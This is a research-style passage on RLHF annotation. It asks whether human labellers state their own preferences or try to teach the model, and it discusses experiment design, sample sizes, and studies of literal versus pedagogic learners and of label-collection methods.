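The table assumes a wordy model, an ideal length of about 200 words and guidelines that stay the same throughout.

| Explanation | Training message instead of report message | Sample of the model's long answers | 150 against 200 words, with training message | Ordinary label follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | No change | Same change, if any, with either message | Mostly 200 | "Prefer" |
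| Teaching | More short answers | Larger change with the training message | More choose 150 | "Learn from" |
| Guideline compliance | No change | No change | Whatever the guidelines favour | The guidelines |
| Strategic | Each person moves toward their own aim | Larger change with the training message | Depends on the person's aim | "Learn from" |
| Non-attitude | No change | No change | About half each | Neither |

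A teacher who expects the model to overshoot might still choose 200 words, so that column is weaker evidence than the others. The experiment also can't distinguish strategic annotators from teachers when both would push the model in the same direction. If everyone told about training starts choosing shorter answers, and the developer wanted shorter answers too, those annotators could be either strategic or teaching.

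Three of the explanations predict no change from the message, and the other columns help to tell them apart. Repeating some pairs also helps, because someone following a clear guideline will usually give the same answer twice and someone with no view won't. Different annotators will fit different rows, so the averages may show a mixture.

### How many people it takes

Suppose people who expect a report choose the shorter answer 62% of the time and people who expect to train a model choose it 70% of the time. By the comparison formula, that change raises the fitted strength of the dislike of length from 0.49 to 0.85, an increase of almost three quarters. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

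$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.70 \times 0.30)}{(0.70 - 0.62)^2} \approx 546$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

Judgments from one person aren't independent, though, because someone who likes short answers will choose them again and again. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If it is 0.1 and each person judges 20 pairs, the researcher has to multiply the number of judgments by

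$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

This gives about 1,580 judgments, or 80 people, in each group. Asking each person for more judgments only slightly reduces the number of people needed. With 40 pairs each, the experiment still needs 67 people per group, and it would need at least 55 however many pairs each person judged.

The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 4,038 choices between two versions of a text, one of them with more of the words that training on human feedback seems to have made common. People chose that version 52.4% of the time. The reported variance is 0.104 between people and 0.006 between items. An evenly split choice has a total variance of 0.25, so if 0.104 is a variance, the intraclass correlation is about 0.4 and the experiment would need 235 people per group. If 0.104 is really a standard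 deviation, the correlation is about 0.04 and 49 people per group would be enough. The reported model fit looks more consistent with the smaller correlation, but a researcher should run a small pilot before settling on a number.

Eighty people per group is enough to compare the two messages. To show that the sample of long answers matters more to people who expect to train a model, the researcher has to compare two differences, which is a noisier comparison. If only the people who saw both the training message and the sample move from 62% to 70%, the experiment needs about 163 people in each of four groups, or roughly 650 people making about 13,000 judgments. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example, the judgments would cost about $6,500.

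### How the test can mislead

Annotators who read that a model will learn from them, and then see ten rambling answers, may guess that the researcher wants them to choose short ones. To measure the effect of such guesses, the researcher can have another group judge the same pairs under the report message, with an added note that people are expected to choose shorter answers. If the note shifts choices by only two points, such guesses are unlikely to explain an eight-point shift under the training message.

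The training message might also prompt people to follow social norms without thinking about the learner, which is how Treiman and colleagues explain the rejected offers in the ultimatum game. An annotator told that a model will learn from their choice could pick the more respectable answer, whatever the model's faults. The researcher can check this by showing some people samples from a wordy model and others samples from a terse one. Teachers should push the wordy model toward shorter answers and the terse one toward longer answers, but people who only want to set a good example should choose the same kind of answer in both cases.

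Paid workers may skip the message. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let people playing the ultimatum game read about how their choices would train an AI. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a later experiment, a longer explanation barely changed reading time or behaviour.

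If only half the annotators take in the message, an eight-point effect shrinks to four points and the experiment needs about 327 people per group instead of 80. The researcher could put the message on its own page and ask at the end what the labels were for. The main comparison should still include everyone as originally assigned, not only those who answer correctly. Annotators who remember the message may have been more conscientious to begin with, as may the readers in *Opting In?*, who had chosen to read.

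The most serious problem is that annotators may already know they are training a model. Someone who has labelled data for a year has probably read this in the job advertisement, the guidelines and the project's name. They may not believe a message saying their work is for a one-off report, or they may go on working as they always have. Both groups would then teach equally, and the experiment would find no difference. New recruits avoid this problem, but the developer needs to understand the labels of experienced annotators. For them, comparing samples of wordy and terse answers is more promising, because it works even if everyone believes they are training a model.

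Even a null result would not rule out a modest amount of teaching. With 80 people per group and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on the difference is nearly six points.

### What public datasets can show

Very few existing datasets can be used to detect even some of the inconsistency in annotators' judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice, and usually lack reworded items or dates. With PRISM, researchers can see whether a person's rating of an identical response changed. With PluriHarms, researchers can compare 100 people's ratings of identical requests, but not of a model's responses, and Li and colleagues told the raters to apply their own values and judgment.

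Neither dataset can show whether people were teaching, because neither varied what people believed about how their answers would be used. A researcher could compare datasets whose annotators were given different descriptions of the task, but those datasets would also differ in their annotators, models and guidelines. A developer's own records are a little better. If they include dates, annotator identities and every version of the guidelines, the developer can check whether labels on the same pairs changed after a new model was introduced while the instructions stayed the same.

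Each published experiment contains only part of the test. *Opting In?* and the earlier ultimatum-game studies varied what people knew about AI training, but the participants were dividing money. *Too Good to Be Real?* asked two questions about the same pair of answers, but neither was about a learner. Wu's participants compared real model responses, but all of them were told the task was "AI response evaluation". The simplest version of the full test, with two messages and 80 people in each group, would use about 3,200 labels, a tiny fraction of what Meta collected for Llama 2.

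## How to read and collect labels when the annotators' aim is unknown

Few developers will run such a test before they next train a model, and nobody recorded the aims of the people who produced the labels they already have. They have to decide how to interpret those labels, and they can collect the next batch in a way that lets them guess less about the annotators' aims.

### Which mistake costs less

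A literal learner or a pedagogic learner may meet either kind of annotator, which makes four pairings. Milli and Dragan rank them by U, a payoff that the person and the learner share, such as how accurately the learner works out what the person wants. Write U(teacher, literal) for the payoff when a teacher meets a literal learner, and so on, with the person always first. Then

$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{pedagogic}) \ge U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pedagogic})$$

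The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best learner for a teacher, so the literal learner can't beat it there.
2. A teacher adapts to the literal learner, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does.
3. The literal learner is by definition the best learner for a literal person, so the pedagogic learner can't beat it there.

The walk on the grass shows how large the gaps can be. The score for the learner's belief is 1 minus the square of the probability the learner gives to the wrong answer. If grass is allowed half the time, the average scores after one walk are as follows.

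| Walker | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching (always takes the most informative route) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Literal | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The literal learner has the better worst case, 0.83 against 0.75. The ranking of the scores guarantees this in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the literal learner does better on average. In this example the literal learner scores 0.08 higher when the walker is literal and 0.06 lower when the walker is teaching, so it is the better choice on average unless more than 60% of walkers teach. Scores of 1.00, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 have the same ranking, but with them the pedagogic learner would do better on average once about 11% of walkers were teaching. A developer who cares about the average result therefore needs some idea of how many annotators teach and how much each wrong assumption about their aim lowers the score.

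The proof assumes that the person and the learner want the same outcome, which rules out strategic annotators. It also assumes that the teacher does no worse with a literal learner than a literal person would. Milli and Dragan allow the teacher to be irrational in any way that meets this condition, but the writer who tripled the warnings and the annotator who picked the shorter answer 95 times in 100 both fail it. A developer can check the condition by training one reward model on ordinary labels and another on labels from people who were asked only which answer they prefer, then testing both on pairs where one answer is plainly wrong. If the model trained on ordinary labels does worse, the developer can't use the ranking to justify reading those labels literally.

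### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the experiment in which people crossed coloured tiles either for points or to show a partner which colours were safe. Each of the three colours could be safe or unsafe, so a learner had to work out from a person's route which of eight combinations was right. The pedagogic learner used a published model of how people teach, with the settings that best fit these same routes.

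As the ranking predicts, the literal learner did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic learner did with people who weren't. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when both learned from people who had been asked to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the literal learner did at least as well. The pedagogic learner did better when simulated people followed the model of teaching exactly, so its failure to do better with real teachers must come from some difference between them and the model.

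Some of the people asked to teach didn't seem to be teaching. The teaching model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better description of 89.7% of the people playing for points. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed.

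They also tried assuming that each person teaches on some moves and not on others. When they assumed that everyone taught on half their moves, which was the best single estimate for the group, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When they estimated the share separately for each person, its accuracy was again 90%. So variation between people hurt it more than the average amount of teaching did. A correction that suits a pool of annotators on average can therefore still be wrong for many of them.

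The mixture can't be the whole explanation, though, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. At 90%, the pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal one. In the walker example with 70% teachers, the pedagogic learner also wins, 0.925 to 0.911. Real people must depart from the model of teaching in other ways nobody has identified, and the literal learner performed better despite them. This is probably the best argument for reading labels literally by default. Nobody has a tested model of how annotators teach language models, so any correction would rest on a cruder guess about people than the one that failed here.

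### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of people may not repair the pedagogic learner. Milli and Dragan gave it a mixture of teaching and literal moves, which predicted the routes far better than either pure model, but the learner's accuracy didn't improve. They explain that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

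The proof uses a small made-up dataset that is easy to apply to annotators. Suppose nine annotators compare a short answer with a long one and can call it a tie. Of the three who want shorter answers, two choose the short one and one calls it a tie. Of the six who want longer answers, four choose the long one and two call it a tie.

Model 1 predicts exactly these proportions. Model 2 correctly predicts the choices of people who want short answers, but wrongly predicts that those who want long ones will call a tie two times in three. The nine choices are four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

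Now a learner uses each model to work backwards from a choice to the annotator's aim, starting from even odds. A choice of the short or the long answer reveals the aim under both models, so only the three ties matter. Model 1 gives a tie even odds of coming from either kind of annotator, and so gives the three true aims a combined probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.125$$

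Model 2 gives a tie a two-thirds chance of coming from someone who wants long answers, which was true of two of the three:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

So the worse predictor gives the better inference. The last expression in the published version has an exponent of 3, which appears to be a mistake, because only two of the ties came from people who want long answers. That exponent would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

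Model 2 does better because its mistake offsets an error in the learner's starting odds, which were even although twice as many annotators wanted long answers. With the right starting odds, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 scores 0.128. Developers have neither a perfect model nor the right starting odds, a combination that would be hard to beat, and improving one part of an imperfect model can expose errors in another.

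Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on labels it hasn't seen. This check is limited when the annotators' aim is unknown, because a version that corrects for teaching might predict new labels better without getting closer to what annotators want. To find out whether the correction helps, a developer needs cases where the aim is known. The developer could give a few people an aim, such as "you want answers under 200 words, but accuracy matters more", collect their labels with and without a request to teach, and see whether the reward model with or without the correction recovers the aim.

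### How much a wrong reading can cost

A literal reading is safer than a bad correction, but it can still cause serious errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a person departs from rational choice with robots that assume the standard formula. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality. In one example, a person heads for a reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes they can see both concludes that the reward they chose is worth nearly as much as the other.

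Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They prove that in the worst case a tiny error in it can produce an enormous error in the inferred goals. But they had to construct that case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoother assumption, roughly that raising the value of an option never makes people less inclined to choose it, the error has a limit:

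$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{inferred weight} - \text{true weight})^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

D measures how far the person's real choices are from the ones the model predicts (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and c measures how sharply choices respond to a change in the weight. Hong and colleagues studied demonstrations, but a comparison is a choice between two options, so their bound also applies to the annotator whose true weight on an extra 100 words is -0.5. The literal formula predicts that this annotator will choose the shorter answer 62% of the time. If they teach a little and choose it 70% of the time, D is 0.013 and c is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the squared error is at most 0.126. The inferred weight is -0.85, which gives an actual squared error of 0.121.

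If the annotator chooses the shorter answer 95% of the time, the limit rises to 12.7 and the actual squared error to 6.0. As their choices approach certainty, c approaches zero and the limit disappears. Annotators who teach only slightly therefore do limited harm, but if they almost always choose by one feature, that is a reason to look closer before training on the labels. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals, both in simulated tasks and with real people's demonstrations.

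Assuming some noise in people's choices, as the standard formula does, also seems to help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes later theoretical work by Skalse and Abate, in which a learner that assumed perfect choices could tolerate no error in its model of the person, while one that assumed noisy choices could tolerate a range of errors. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person had. In the extreme case it learns the opposite of the truth, but some errors of this kind do much less damage, so the paper proposes erring systematically toward those. Comparisons have an advantage here because the developer knows which answers the annotator saw. With a demonstration, the developer doesn't know which answers the writer considered or had time to write.

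### The case for correcting

Learners that assume people are trying to be informative have done well in several experiments. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their value, and a teacher who knew the values sent a chat message after each round. The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people, then paired 148 new teachers with artificial learners.

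Their literal learner used only what a message stated outright. Their pragmatic learner also took a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and lowered its estimate of any feature the teacher left out. Over ten rounds, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. Human learners earned 44.3%, though they had the advantage of seeing their score.

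*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* applies the same idea to comparisons. People choose the better of two mushrooms, say which one's colour, shape or smell they prefer, and describe which features mattered. The paper treats every feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps those features between the two mushrooms and assumes the person would make the same choice. With six features, one of which matters, a single answer can yield 31 extra comparisons.

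In simulations and in a study of 36 people, this method learned people's goals from fewer comparisons than a method that used only their choices, especially when few features mattered. It also did better on flight bookings, where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions into a list of relevant features. People who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer than people who only chose, and reported no more frustration. But each group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in time or frustration.

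Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Milli and Dragan's warning in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They asked 99 people to advise imaginary tourists who were picking mushrooms. Some tourists would visit only the patch in view, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Participants could give an instruction, such as which mushroom to take, or a description, such as how bad blue mushrooms are. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others.

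A learner reading this advice doesn't know whether the guide had only the present patch in mind, just as a developer doesn't know whether an annotator was judging a pair of responses or thinking about the future model. Sumers and colleagues compared ways of handling this uncertainty. The table gives the average reward a learner using each one would earn in later patches.

| Learner | Average future reward |
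|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide thought only of the present patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide thought of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist would visit | 0.93 |
| Infers from the advice how far ahead the guide was thinking | 0.94 |

The learner that inferred the guide's aim did slightly better than even the one that had the correct figure, probably because guides didn't always plan as far ahead as they were asked to. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't have to assume in advance whether people are teaching. It can estimate the aim and the goal together, as long as people with different aims produce visibly different data.

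### Why this is harder with text

The guides' choice between an instruction and a description showed their aims. But a click on the shorter answer looks the same whether the annotator prefers that answer or wants the model to learn from it. To estimate an annotator's aim, a developer would need many of that annotator's clicks and would need to know how a teacher's clicks differ from those of someone who really cares about length.

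The successful learners also had few possibilities to consider. The tile experiment had eight possible sets of values, and the mushroom guides had 25 ways of phrasing their advice. A pedagogic learner has to calculate how convincing each of the person's possible actions would have been under every goal the person might have. A comparison allows only two actions, but the possible goals would include every scoring rule a large neural network could represent.

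The features were also known. In the chat game, the researchers hand-wrote the lists of words for each colour and shape. A mushroom's smell and colour can be swapped freely, but *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* acknowledges that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts may be hard. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite the answers, but changing one feature may alter others.

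An annotator's silence about a feature is also harder to interpret. Suppose an annotator chooses a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one and writes only "too long", perhaps because the error seemed too obvious to mention. A learner that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant would swap the correctness of the two answers and record that a short, wrong answer beats a long, correct one. The annotator who overstated a dislike of length caused the same mistake by accident, but here the correction would cause it.

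A literal reading therefore seems the better default for labels that a developer already has, with corrections only for features where there is separate evidence of teaching. Suppose that, in a sample, annotators' own preferences imply a length weight of -0.49 points per 100 words, while the ordinary labels imply -0.85. The developer could add back 0.36 points per 100 words. It should then check the trained model for other changes, since Lamparth and colleagues found that adjusting the reward for length also changed a model's confidence and accuracy.

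### Asking for preference and advice separately

When collecting new labels, the developer's simplest option is to ask annotators which answer they prefer and, separately, which one the model should learn from. The reward model can then train on the preferences, and the developer can read the answers to the second question for unnoticed habits in the model. Annotators who want to correct the model can do so in the second question without distorting their stated preferences.

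Asking the second question about only some pairs keeps the cost moderate. At 50 cents a judgment, 10,000 comparisons cost $5,000, and asking for advice on 2,000 of them adds $1,000. Annotators may still let one answer influence the other, and their answers will depend on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people rate the harm of two pairs of prompts that differed only in phrasing. The average rating moved by 17.7 points out of 100, though the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", since few researchers have studied how small changes affect people's answers.

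A developer steers annotators when the second question contains the answer. For example, "Which would help the model stop rambling?" reveals what the developer thinks is wrong, so annotators' replies can't confirm that the model rambles. A developer can also steer the result without changing the question, by acting only on advice it already agreed with.

### Letting annotators put the lesson into words

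An annotator who can write "this one is better, but the model explains too much in general" doesn't need to pick a worse answer to make that point. People also seem less inclined to exaggerate in words. In the mushroom experiment, participants acting as guides could sometimes help a tourist more by calling a feature better than it was, but they regularly described it truthfully. This may be partly because they knew the exact value of every feature in the game.

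Comments also show which stage of teaching the annotator has reached. In the chat game, teachers began by describing what was valuable and moved to plain praise or criticism as the learner improved. Overall, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism and 34% included a description. A "good" written late in a project may therefore mean "good, for this model", so the developer should store the date and model version with each comment.

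Comments take time to write, and someone has to turn them into training data. A minimum length would again lead annotators to invent reasons, as they tend to do in written explanations. It is probably better to keep the comment optional and ask for it only when the annotator thinks the preferred answer would teach the model something wrong.

Giving annotators a list of ready-made lessons is cheaper and makes their comments easy to count, but they will then notice the faults on the list and overlook others. An AI system that suggests or edits comments steers annotators in the same way. One precaution is to collect free-form comments first and build the list from them. Annotators who write general criteria for the model are in effect writing rubrics.

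### Showing people what the model does now

Annotators who intend to teach will do so better if they know what the model has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied teachers who choose both the pairs of options and the answers. When a learner picks a pair, it doesn't know which option the person will choose, so on average the answer can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the goal can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of them. In simulation, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions.

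Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns, because none of them knew what the others had taught and they repeated it. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the learner show the teacher a pair that the learner could already rank. In one version, the learner chose a pair that summed up its beliefs. In the other, it chose the pair that would best correct the teacher's outdated idea of those beliefs.

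They tested both with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher. The correcting version brought the learner closer to the true goal than the summary or no information did. In the rounds taught by people, it did better than no information but no better than the summary.

Annotators on a large project are in a similar position. Forty people may each try to correct the same habit without knowing that the others are too, and the model then overshoots. A weekly sample of the current model's answers would show them that the habit has gone. The developer has to keep the sample current, because old answers would prompt people to correct faults the model no longer has. Most annotators can't choose their pairs, so they would gain less from the sample than the teachers in these experiments.

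The sample will also encourage teaching among people who would otherwise have answered literally. That helps when the question is what the model should learn but does harm when the question is what people prefer, so it seems best to show the sample only to people answering the first question. The choice of outputs can also steer annotators, as the choice of driving video did in Dandekar and colleagues' study. A developer who shows ten rambling answers when nearly all of the model's thousand answers are good will get labels that penalize rambling. A random sample, drawn by a rule fixed in advance, avoids this.

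### Training annotators to fit the formula

A developer can also change how people label instead of changing the learner. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew what a perfect learner should recover.

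People can compare such clips by the total points in each one, as most training methods assume, or by regret, meaning how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible play. The two can disagree, since a vehicle may pick up coins in a clip while making poor moves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing when judged by points, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret.

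In the first study they displayed the points or the regret beside each clip, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the right scores. In the second they trained people to calculate either points or regret. In the third they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Two follow-ups tested whether training carried over to a new game with a spaceship, and whether wording mattered more on a grid with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random.

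| Change | Standard people were meant to use | People per group | Did labels fit that standard better than the control group's? | Did the learned scores produce good play more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Points | 39 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| Figures displayed | Regret | 43 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
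| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Expected outcome | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

These results are encouraging for a low-effort method, though the groups were small in every study but the first. Training had a clear effect in the game where people learned it. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and its effects were small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the regret training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating.

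In the row where training backfired, people trained to add up points gave labels that fitted the formula much better, but the learner then did worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the points formula, under which labels may not reveal the true values. Milli and Dragan describe the same gap between prediction and inference. A developer who had checked only how well the labels fitted the formula would have called the training a success. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to make people think about expected outcomes instead significantly shifted their answers toward regret.

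For single answers from a language model, the difference between these formulas largely disappears, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out. Their approach would matter more for long conversations and for agents that act in many steps. But a developer could adapt it to teaching by explaining to annotators that the reward model treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so someone who always picks the shorter answer may teach it that length matters more than being right. The developer could also ask annotators to judge each pair on its merits and report the model's habits in a comment. An annotator who wants to teach well and believes the explanation has a reason to answer literally. No experiment has yet tested such instructions on people who label text.

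Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their values without changing the values. Their experiment can't show whether that distinction would hold in ordinary annotation, because the researchers supplied the values. With text, nobody can look up the true score of an answer, and an instruction about how to judge easily becomes an instruction about what to prefer. Telling annotators to ignore what the model will learn concerns the method, whereas telling them to ignore how long an answer is decides the outcome of many comparisons.

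Whether it is acceptable to train annotators to prefer short answers depends on their role. Coyne observes that developers often leave the reasons for choices like this partly or entirely unstated. A developer who hires people to apply its own policy can train them this way, because their labels are supposed to match its judgment. If it hires doctors for their medical knowledge, or a sample of the public to decide how a model should behave, the same training would replace their answers with the developer's own.
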